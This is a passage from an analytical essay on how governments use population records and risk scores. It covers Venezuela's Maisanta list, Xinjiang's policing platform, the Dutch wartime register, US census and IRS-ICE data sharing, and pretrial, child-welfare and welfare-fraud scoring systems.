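A government can punish opponents it has identified without arresting them. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had petitioned for a vote to recall him from office. It turned them into a searchable database called Maisanta and distributed it to government offices. Hsieh and colleagues (2011), cited by Xu, found that after the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents dropped by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

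No government could easily imprison millions of voters, but an official can look up a name in seconds before giving someone a job. Acting against each person took so little effort that even a mild opponent was worth punishing. Chávez also did not need secret surveillance, because people had to identify themselves to sign the petition.

Surveillance can also harm people the state never punishes. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched the population through informers, and Xu notes that large-scale in-person surveillance damages social trust and economic growth.

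He thinks modern dictators seldom use it partly because of these costs, and partly because a large force of agents could threaten the ruler. Digital systems need fewer agents and are easier to disguise. They may also do less harm to trust, because a camera can't betray a friendship as a colleague can. But it will take decades to find out whether people who grew up with digital surveillance trust each other less.

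### Xinjiang

The mass detentions in Xinjiang are evidence against the idea that good information leads governments to arrest a few radicals and leave everyone else alone. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in this region of north-western China, and few populations have ever been watched more closely. Riots there in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013. From 2017 the government detained perhaps a million people or more in what it called vocational training centres.

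Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles and electricity meters. It flags people for officials to investigate, and the officials decide whom to detain. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained the phone app officers use with the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used more electricity than normal, drove someone else's car or had been abroad for too long. Avoiding the front door, not socialising with neighbours and using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, also counted as suspicious.

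Officials claimed that the system targeted terrorists precisely, but much of it seems to have worked by simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may use more sophisticated methods. The government had enormous amounts of data about people, but matching a rule like this is very weak evidence that someone is planning an attack.

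According to a leaked bulletin from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds lost their freedom. For many of the others, the bulletin lists practical obstacles: some had moved away or died, and public officials and students were "difficult to handle". It describes people who are difficult to check as "risks within risks" and orders local governments to try harder.

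Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses another leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse these people of planning or supporting violence. Officials detained one woman because she had received four calls from her sister abroad. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission and being born after the 1980s. Trying to be less visible could also lead to detention, since repeatedly switching off a phone was another reason given.

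An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that police first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos or taken part in riots. Then each area received a quota, and police began arresting drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy. Later, officials had so many flags to check that they asked leading questions and filled in whatever answer would close the case. The platform was supposed to make policing more precise, but it was collecting bad data.

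Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, reports that hacked police spreadsheets from Konasheher county covered about 286,000 people, essentially the whole population. In these records, 12.3–12.7% of adults from ethnic minorities were in camps, detention centres or prisons, and the government knew almost every one of them by name. The combined detention rate was over 64 times China's national imprisonment rate.

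The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the bulletin. The Chinese government told one of the ICIJ's media partners that the leaked documents were "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that the centres taught language and job skills and that there had been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang for three years. But specialists in Chinese official documents judged the ICIJ's files authentic, and several separate leaks describe the same system.

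### A few radicals or a whole people

Poor police information partly reconciles Xinjiang with Xu's theory. On this account, the platform was too crude to find real militants, so police detained anyone who looked slightly suspicious, much as Saddam's army attacked Kurds it couldn't tell apart. But a government that only wanted better targeting would have been alarmed to find so many harmless people in its camps, and Chinese leaders wanted more people detained. Official documents told police to round up everyone "who should be rounded up", and the bulletin treated people who had escaped detention as the main problem. According to ChinaFile, a leaked 2018 speech by the minister of public security suggests that Xi Jinping knowingly supported the campaign and spending on more detention facilities.

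It seems more likely that the government had defined its targets so broadly that better information could not have spared many people. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, examined the recorded reasons for interning 311 people and concluded that the state was punishing normal religious practice. If praying regularly or having a brother in Turkey makes someone a target, a system that detects these things accurately will produce a very long list. Quotas made matters worse, because police who have to detain a fixed number of people will do so regardless of the data.

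The cases differ in how much the regime knew and in whether it feared particular people or distrusted a whole group.

| | Hard for the regime to read | Easy for the regime to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime fears particular opponents | Chinese counties before Golden Shield: more spending on everyone | Chinese counties after Golden Shield, Sunni officers in Iraq: arrests of individuals |
| Regime distrusts the whole group | Kurds in Iraq: attacks on entire communities | Uyghurs in Xinjiang: mass detention, one named person at a time |

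Better information helps a regime that fears only particular opponents to arrest them without punishing everyone around them. If the regime distrusts the whole group, better information seems to change only the method of collective punishment. That may still matter to individuals, since nearly nine in ten adults from Konasheher's minorities were not in detention when police compiled the files. Without a register, an equally hostile government might have attacked whole villages, or it might have lacked the means to detain so many people. Nobody can say which, and four or five cases from very different countries can't establish a general rule.

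A government's hostility is better judged by what it treats as an offence before it has the data. Inferring hostility from a mass detention and then using it to explain the detention is circular. Few people organise protests, so a government that punishes only this will find few offenders however much it learns. Xinjiang had already outlawed beards, veils and many kinds of prayer before the mass detentions began. A government with laws like those would have found offenders in most Uyghur families as soon as it could see into their homes.

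Surveillance can also make a government more hostile. Zenz attributes the camps to political paranoia among leaders who came to see threats everywhere. A platform that sends local officials 24,000 names in a week probably adds to such fears, because it presents each person as a suspect. The platform's data also affected people who had escaped detention. Human Rights Watch found that by 2019 some authorities were using it to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work in other parts of China.

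## What happens to records when rulers or rules change?

Police in Xinjiang built their platform to find suspects, and within two years some officials were using its data to choose factory workers. This is repurposing, or using records for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Most repurposing is routine, and much of it is useful. TIGTA (2026), the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, counted 1,124 known agreements by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to share tax data with outside organisations. The vast majority help state and local governments.

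People decide whether to register based on their current government and its promises, but the record may outlast both. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a hostile government or a hostile rule. Someone registering today might reasonably ignore that risk, but the chance of at least one over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In the threshold model, a person can become a target even if neither they nor the accuracy of their record changes, because new rulers can define targets differently and use the records they inherit to find people who fit.

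### A card for every resident of the Netherlands

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since the mid-nineteenth century. By 1940 they held a card for every resident, which included the person's religion. Few people seem to have found this strange, because Dutch schools, newspapers, unions and political parties were mostly organized by religion.

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. In January 1941, the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their municipality. About 160,000 people did, and the Germans counted roughly 140,000 of them as fully Jewish. Those who stayed away risked prison, and many officials could check a person's religion on their registration card. Jacob Lentz, who ran the national inspectorate of population registers, designed an identity card that was extremely hard to forge. Jews' cards were marked with a large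 J. Amsterdam city officials drew the Germans a map with one dot for every ten Jews.

Deportation trains began to leave in July 1942. On 27 March 1943, a resistance group that included the artist Willem Arondeus dressed as policemen, talked their way into the Amsterdam registry, sedated the guards and set off explosives among the cards. Sympathetic firemen then used more water than they needed. The group is usually credited with destroying only about 15% of the cards, and officials could reconstruct some of those from copies held elsewhere. The Germans executed twelve of those involved. British aircraft bombed the central file of identity cards in The Hague in April 1944, but by then the Germans had deported most of their victims.

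### How much of the killing does the register explain?

The Netherlands had by far the highest Jewish death rate of the three occupied countries that historians usually compare. The figures below are approximate.

| Country | Jewish population | Share killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 75% |
| Belgium | 65,000 | 40% |
| France | 320,000 | 25% |

*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) treats the Dutch register as a leading example of how population data can help a government commit atrocities. But the Germans had lists of Jews in Belgium and France too. The French census had not asked about religion since 1872, so in the autumn of 1940 the occupiers ordered Jews in their zone to register, and the Paris police built a card index of about 150,000 names. In the Vel' d'Hiv round-up of July 1942, the police used some 27,000 of these cards and arrested about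 13,000 people. Many of the others had heard warnings and left home. An occupier without a register could therefore make one within weeks, and even a good list didn't guarantee an arrest.

The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the Netherlands, France and Belgium, put more weight on who controlled the deportations and how soon Jews could find somewhere to hide. German police could act fairly freely in the Netherlands. In France they depended on the Vichy government, which helped deport foreign Jews but grew less cooperative after church leaders protested in the summer of 1942. Most Jews in Belgium were immigrants with good reason to distrust officials, and underground networks began hiding people early. In the Netherlands, many Jews received temporary exemptions from deportation, which gave them a reason to delay going into hiding.

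*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Marnix Croes, 2006) compares places within the country. Survival ranged from roughly a fifth in the northern provinces of Groningen and Drenthe to about half in Utrecht. All of these places used the same kind of register, so the register can't explain the gap. Croes pointed to how fiercely the local security police and their Dutch helpers hunted for people in hiding. The political scientist Robert Braun later found that Jews were more likely to escape if they lived near a church belonging to a local religious minority, such as Catholics in a Protestant area. Members of these congregations trusted one another and were used to keeping their affairs from outsiders.

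This weakens the simple story but doesn't refute it. The towns compared all had the register, so the comparison can't measure an effect the register had on every town. It may have raised the number of deaths in both Groningen and Utrecht. The register was probably the main factor in how many people the Germans could summon by name in 1942, but how many of them escaped depended more on the police and the neighbours.

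### Japanese Americans in the 1940 census

An invader captured the Dutch register, but a government can also use records against its own people. The 1940 US census recorded race. Soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began to tabulate where Japanese Americans lived, and it later gave the army counts for areas as small as city blocks. The army used these counts to plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast, most of them US citizens. It didn't need names, because soldiers could post the removal orders in the neighbourhoods where Japanese Americans lived.

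Seltzer and Anderson showed in 2007 that the U.S. Census Bureau had released individuals' answers during World War II, which the bureau had denied for decades. In August 1943, the Treasury asked for a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied 79 names within about a week. This was legal because Congress had suspended the confidentiality of the census in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, two years after Americans had filled in their forms.

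The suspension lapsed in 1947. Title 13 of the US Code now allows the bureau to use people's answers only for statistics and bars it from giving an individual's answers to any other agency. Courts can't subpoena them, and an employee who leaks them faces up to five years in prison. But the bureau can still publish counts for small areas. In August 2002, it gave customs officials a list of cities with 1,000 or more people of Arab ancestry, and in December 2003 it gave them a breakdown by ZIP code. Under today's rules, the army could still have obtained much of the data it used in 1942.

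### Kabul and Cox's Bazar

In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, partly to tell insurgents from friends. The Afghan army and police had a payroll database of around half a million people, intended to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who didn't exist. It listed relatives and the village elders who had vouched for each recruit. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured scanners and gained control of government systems. Records kept to confirm that soldiers existed could now be used to identify them as former enemies. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that the Taliban could use the data to hunt for opponents, though it is unclear how systematically they have done so.

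The Rohingya, a Muslim minority, fled mass killings by Myanmar's army in 2017, and most now live in camps around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. The UN refugee agency and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them there, and refugees needed the registration card to get aid. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar the details of at least 830,000 people so that its government could decide whom to allow back. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that refugees it interviewed had not understood or freely agreed to this. The agency replied that it had asked for their consent, but even if it did, families who needed food could hardly have refused.

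### A promise to taxpayers

Immigrants without legal status in the United States owe income tax like anyone else. Since 1996, the IRS has given people who can't get a Social Security number a separate taxpayer number, and it encouraged them to file returns. Many did, partly because a history of paying tax might one day help them stay, and their returns gave the government their current addresses.

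A 1976 law protected that address. Richard Nixon's White House had tried to use tax records against people on its "enemies list", and Congress responded by making returns confidential unless a written exception applied. The IRS long read the exceptions narrowly. Its manual called requests for addresses alone invalid, according to Edwards (2026) in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. In 2017 the IRS told The Washington Post that nothing authorised it to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people.

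The Trump administration took a broader view. In a March 2025 executive order, it told agencies to eliminate "information silos", and in April the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, signed an agreement that let ICE request taxpayers' addresses. The agreement relied on an exception in the tax code, section 6103(i)(2), for investigations of crimes unrelated to tax. Failing to leave the country after a final deportation order can be such a crime.

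The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes three requests that ICE made to the IRS in 2025. In February, before the agreement, ICE asked for the addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet data of about 700,000 people. The IRS refused. In June, ICE asked for data on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million, and an ICE official said the main goal was to add recent addresses to ICE's own data. The IRS refused again because ICE hadn't shown how the data would be relevant to particular criminal cases. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports that the IRS's chief counsel lost his job two days after that refusal.

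In its third request, later in June, ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. ICE named a single employee as "personally and directly engaged" in all the investigations, because the law lets only such people receive the data. Treasury officials told IRS staff to bypass the person who had been reviewing ICE's requests and get approval from someone else, who gave it the same day. On 7 August, the IRS sent ICE 47,289 records, or 3.7% of what ICE had asked for.

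The low percentage had more to do with the script the IRS used to match ICE's list against its own files than with restraint. The law requires an agency to supply a taxpayer's address before it can get one from the IRS. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) reports that the script only checked whether the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code. An entry stating that someone had failed to provide an address could therefore pass if a clerk had filled the gap with 99999, and the IRS disclosed some people's addresses on the basis of such entries. But if ICE had no taxpayer number for a person, the script required an exact match on name and address. It treated "AVE" and "AVE." as different streets, so the IRS withheld other people's addresses because of a full stop.

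### Three lawsuits and two appeals courts

Community groups, unions and others brought three main lawsuits. The rulings can look contradictory because the courts were answering different questions.

| Lawsuit | What it challenged | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | The April 2025 agreement as written | D.C. Circuit refused an injunction, 24 February 2026 |
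| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | What the IRS did under the agreement | D.C. Circuit upheld the block on sharing, 8 September 2026 |
| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | The IRS's change of policy and ICE's use of the addresses | First Circuit heard the government's appeal, early October 2026 |

In the *Centro* case, Edwards held for a unanimous panel that the tax code lets the IRS disclose addresses to officials working on criminal investigations if they make a valid request. The agreement promised only valid requests, so the panel thought the challengers were unlikely to win. The panel expressly gave no view on what the two agencies had done after signing.

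In the second case, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped the IRS in November 2025 from sharing addresses with ICE except in strict compliance with the law. In February 2026, after the IRS had admitted mistakes, she found that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times". According to FedScoop's *IRS broke the law more than 40K times*, this is the number of records that the IRS matched by taxpayer number without confirming that ICE had given the person's address. The IRS matched only the other 4,594 properly, by address. It puts its errors at under 5% of the total, or fewer than 2,400 people, but it counts only cases in which the address from ICE was visibly incomplete, while the judge counted every failure to check. Her finding was not a final judgment. She made it while the case was on appeal, to tell the higher court what she would add to the record if she could.

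On 8 September, the appeals court upheld the judge's block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the court wrote that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code and warned that officials who wilfully disclose protected information could face civil and criminal penalties. The block is still preliminary, and the IRS may answer a request that meets the legal conditions if it notifies the court in advance.

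In the third case, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts barred ICE in February from using the addresses it already had. The government appealed, and at the October hearing the First Circuit's judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No ruling has been reported since.

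### The government's case

Congress wrote in the exception that the IRS "shall disclose" information on a valid request. According to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, the government told the First Circuit that this leaves the IRS no choice, and that Congress deliberately gave names and addresses less protection than income. It also argued that the agreement covers only people under final orders to leave, and that federal law already requires noncitizens to tell Homeland Security where they live. On this view, the IRS is passing on information the government was already entitled to have. The government regards the matching errors as mistakes in one transfer, which it is correcting, and calls the fear of mistaken identity speculative.

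Homeland Security has offered a broader justification, calling data sharing essential for finding violent criminals and security threats, removing noncitizens from voter rolls and checking who receives public benefits, in a statement quoted in JURIST's *US federal judge rules IRS violated federal law*. Many voters would probably agree that one part of a government should be able to use information another part already has.

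The textual argument is fairly strong, and one panel has accepted much of it, but it is weaker as a description of what happened. Nobody can personally investigate 1.28 million people, and ICE had said of its previous request that it mainly wanted better data. Talwani also found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping addresses it obtained for criminal cases away from officers doing ordinary civil deportations. The general justification also extends to voter rolls and benefits, which the exception for criminal investigations does not cover.

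Evidence from an earlier programme casts some doubt on the claim about public safety. Under Secure Communities, which spread county by county from 2008, fingerprints that local police took at every arrest went to immigration officials as well as the FBI. Thomas Miles and Adam Cox (2014) used the staggered rollout to compare crime in counties before and after they joined. The programme led to more than 250,000 detentions but had no observable effect on the overall crime rate. A government that wants to remove people in the country illegally, whether or not they commit other crimes, could still count it as a success.

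### Have immigrants stopped filing?

The direct evidence is thin. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, which gives free help to people on low incomes, told the court that interest in its services had declined significantly. The lead plaintiff in Massachusetts reported losing revenue because fewer people were filing, a claim the government calls unproven. Both organisations were suing to stop the policy, and both serve the people most likely to be frightened by it, so their experience can't show how far filing has fallen nationally.

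Most of the larger figures cited are projections. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated in April 2025 that immigrants without legal status had paid about $66 billion in federal taxes in 2023, and that the agreement could cost the government around $313 billion over ten years. The second figure depends heavily on a guess about how many people would stop paying, and the lab gave a wide range for it. Even a count of returns would be hard to interpret, because filing could also fall if people had left the country, or because a 2025 tax law took the child tax credit away from many families in which the parents have no Social Security number.

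Secure Communities again provides better evidence. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang found that when the programme reached a county, Hispanic citizens became less likely to take up food stamps and subsidised health insurance. As citizens, they could not be deported, but they may have feared drawing attention to relatives who could. If taxpayers react in the same way, the loss won't be limited to people on ICE's list. The tax files would also become a worse source of addresses each year, because ICE's use of them would erode the trust that made them useful.

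In September 2026 the IRS released a draft of the main income tax form that would ask filers about their citizenship for the first time, according to Law360's *IRS Floats Tax Return Form With Question About Citizenship*. Officials looking for noncitizens in the tax files have mostly had to infer status from the type of taxpayer number or bring their own list. If the IRS adopts the question, they could use filers' answers instead.

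### Joining the files

The IRS's script was simple software, and an AI system would not have stumbled over a full stop. Linking two databases means deciding whether two imperfect records describe the same person, and there is a standard way to do it. Each piece of agreement multiplies the odds of a match by the ratio

probability of agreement if the records describe the same person ÷ probability of agreement if they don't

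Suppose a man is in a tax file of 160 million people. The odds that a record picked at random is his are about 1 to 160 million. If the record has his date of birth, which perhaps one person in 25,000 shares, the odds improve by a factor of about 25,000. If it also has his surname, shared by one person in 1,000, and his first name, shared by one in 200, the total improvement is a factor of 5 billion, which brings the odds to about 31 to 1. That is a 97% chance that the record is his, without an address or a taxpayer number.

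For a man whose surname is shared by one person in 100 and first name by one in 50, the same three facts give odds of only about 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance, that the match is correct. This calculation overstates the chance because it treats the three facts as independent and the records as correct. The risk of mistaken identity therefore falls mainly on communities where many people share a few names, as in the Philippines before 1849. More data, such as an old address or an employer, would reduce that risk but make everyone easier to find.

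Current AI systems can standardise badly formatted names and pull addresses out of letters and case notes. ICE is buying tools for the next step, which is using records to choose and locate people to deport. In April 2025, it awarded the data-analysis company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system intended to help officers choose whom to deport and follow each case. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, based on its user guide. ELITE puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each and scores how likely their address is to be current. Its sources include the federal health department, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In December 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Medicaid could share basic details such as addresses with ICE, but not health records.

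An address score of this kind means officers waste fewer trips, so it becomes worth pursuing people who would once have been too much trouble. A map also makes it easier for officers to target a neighbourhood instead of a person. Residents who appear in no database may then find officers at their door because of where their neighbours live.

### What protected people, and for how long

Confidentiality laws have worked best when they left officials little to decide. Title 13 makes no exception for law enforcement, so an agency that wants names from the census has to get Congress to change the law. The tax code has a long list of exceptions, so an agency that wants addresses only has to argue that it fits one. Even a strict law can't protect records from a ruler who can ignore or rewrite it. In January 1942, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court held that it had no power to review the occupiers'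 decrees.

American courts did have that power, and the IRS told its inspector general that it had shared nothing more with ICE under the agreement. But the first order against sharing came three and a half months after the transfer, and the order against using the addresses came after six months. Such orders can't undo what officers have already learned. TIGTA reports that ICE has confirmed it will not look at or use the data while the lawsuits continue, which outsiders would find hard to verify. The orders also don't cover other suppliers. In June 2026, ICE agreed to a subscription for taxpayer numbers from private providers, officially for fraud investigations. Critics call such contracts a way round the courts, according to TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026).

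Keeping records in separate agencies helped for a while. ICE had to ask the IRS for addresses, which gave IRS lawyers two chances to refuse. If ICE could have searched the tax files itself, nobody could have refused, and there would probably have been no lawsuit because nobody outside would have known. The plaintiffs say that the IRS is now building a single database of all its taxpayer data and that officials have sought a general agreement to let other agencies check their records against it. The government denies having such a policy. Separation also depends on the people who enforce it. Besides the chief counsel, the acting head of the IRS left over the deal with ICE (ABC News, *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*, 2026).

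Destroying records is the surest protection if it happens in time. The Amsterdam group acted eight months after the deportations began. When New York City created an identity card in 2014 for all residents, whatever their immigration status, it planned ahead by reserving the option to destroy its copies of applicants' documents at the end of 2016. After Donald Trump won that year's election, two state legislators sued to preserve the copies, arguing that they might be needed for security. A judge ruled for the city in 2017.

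Destroying records can also hurt the people they describe. Britain let Caribbean migrants of the "Windrush generation" settle legally after the Second World War, but many never received papers. In 2010, the Home Office destroyed the landing cards that recorded their arrival, which its staff had sometimes used to confirm a person's history. From 2012, new rules required employers, landlords and hospitals to check people's immigration status, and people who had lived in Britain for half a century lost jobs and medical care because they couldn't prove it. The Home Office detained some of them and deported others. New Yorkers still had their cards after the city no longer needed its copies, but the Home Office had held the only copy of each landing card.

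## Do automated risk scores reduce state intervention in people's lives?

Democratic governments mostly use people's records for the purposes they collected them for, including deciding whom to check, visit or jail. Many now use risk scores to help make these decisions. The scores estimate, for instance, how likely a person is to miss a court date or to be claiming too much in benefits. Supporters hope that officials will leave people alone when they can see that those people are low-risk, as the overseer with the low threshold did in the threshold model. The best evidence that this happens comes from a simulation and a randomised trial, but agencies that have adopted scores outside trials have a much worse record.

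### Fewer defendants in jail, in a simulation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on New York City cases to predict what defendants would do if released. The researchers calculated that judges who followed the model's ranking could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The city's judges had jailed about 26% of defendants, so the share could have fallen to about 15%.

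A claim like this is hard to test because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers got around part of this problem by comparing judges, since courts assign cases more or less at random and some judges release many more people than others. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing those the model rated riskiest, until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. This simulated jailing resulted in less crime than the stricter judge's decisions did.

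That comparison is fairly convincing, but it only tests jailing more people. The 41.9% figure comes from a simulation that also frees people whom judges had jailed, so it depends on the assumption that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. In the same simulation, a court could jail as many people as before and cut crime by up to 24.7%, which a judge facing nervous voters might well prefer to jailing fewer people.

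### Judges who ignored the score

Kentucky tried something similar with real judges. A 2011 law required them to consider a defendant's risk score, and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson (*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, 2018) found that judges set bail quite differently at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly. This increase shrank as judges returned to their old habits. More than half of it had gone by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Nobody monitored how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

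Judges have reason to be cautious because they never find out if they jail a harmless person, but may see it in the news if they free someone who then attacks somebody. A risk score doesn't change this incentive, but an official recommendation might. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations attached to the scores changed but the predictions did not. The recommendations themselves affected judges' decisions, perhaps because a judge who follows one can share the blame if things go wrong. Some of the Kentucky law's effect therefore didn't come from judges knowing more about defendants.

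Discretion also helped some defendants more than others. The Intercept reports that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson told the site that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

Judges outside Kentucky have also overridden recommendations. In Harris County, Texas, they departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions and visited eight jurisdictions, notes that the officers who prepare the scores can override them too. Some of this resistance may be reasonable. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that scores can misrepresent risks in ways that undermine the legitimacy of officials who rely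 on them, and examines how this worry affects judges.

Virginia gave judges risk scores at sentencing, hoping to keep the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Sentences got shorter for people with low scores and longer for those with high scores, and overall imprisonment did not detectably fall. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Virginia and Kentucky to argue that a score's effect depends crucially on how judges use it.

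The most encouraging American example is New Jersey, which introduced a risk score in 2017 and almost abolished cash bail at the same time. At the end of 2018 it had 44% fewer people in jail awaiting trial than at the end of 2015. But some of the fall came before the new system started, and the change to cash bail would have led to the release of many poor defendants even without a score.

### A score for child protection workers

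A Colorado county has run the most careful test of a risk score so far. When someone reports a child to the child welfare agency's hotline, a team of about five social workers has a few minutes to decide whether to investigate the family. They investigate about 30% of reports. The score, from 1 to 20, estimates the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is under 0.5% for a child who scores 1 and 48% for a child who scores 20. The score is based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation.

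In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned households to two groups between November 2020 and March 2022. Workers could see the score for families in only one group. The researchers then followed 4,681 children through the state's hospital records, because the agency's own records show only the abuse it finds.

Children in the first group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment did meet the standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, though they hadn't said how they would combine them. All six were better in the first group. This is good evidence that the score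 helped, but a single trial gives only a rough estimate of how much.

The total number of investigations did not change, but the workers visited different families. Surprisingly, they did not visit children with high scores any more often than before. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to dig through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed in the home. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the score did better than the score would have done alone. Following the score mechanically would also probably have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

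When workers couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another child with a similar score. When they could see it, they investigated both groups at similar rates, and the researchers saw no sign that the Black children came to more harm as a result. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some comparison groups had as few as 23, so this finding could easily change in a larger trial.

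Families as a whole faced the same amount of intervention, but it was better targeted, as the threshold model predicts for an agency with more cases than staff. Kentucky's judges used their discretion to return to their earlier practice, while Colorado's social workers used theirs to consider facts that the score left out. A social worker can also learn something from a visit, whereas a judge who detains someone learns nothing about whether detention was necessary.

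### Dutch parents and the childcare allowance

Welfare fraud systems have done the most damage. The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits led politicians to demand a crackdown. That year, the tax administration began using a self-learning model to estimate which applications were likely to contain errors or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the officials had no information about why the model had picked a file.

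The financial harm came from how officials applied the law, not from a high score itself. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare bill lost the allowance for the whole year, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Appeals seldom helped because the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

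It is hard to say how much of this the model caused, because officials also acted on tips about childminding agencies and in some cases stopped payments to all of an agency's customers. Enforcement grew in these years, but the model and the political crackdown began at the same time. The model probably affected which parents came under suspicion more than how harshly officials treated them. A more accurate model would still have flagged parents who were missing a receipt, and officials would still have treated them as fraudsters.

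### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme worked without prediction. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients reported each fortnight with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office for a longer period, often a full year. If the figures didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights.

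Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. The tax office records her income for the year as A$26,000. The system averages this over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

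Most recipients were in her position to some extent. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, only about 5% of people on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and less than 3% of people on youth payments had a stable income over the year. Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but the official inquiry found that they did so "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

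The inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. The table draws on long extracts from its report quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | About 20,000 a year, those most likely to involve large overpayments | 866,857 planned for the first three financial years |
| Who had to find the evidence | An official, who could require details from employers | The recipient, usually online |
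| How far back | Reviews took place every year | About five years |

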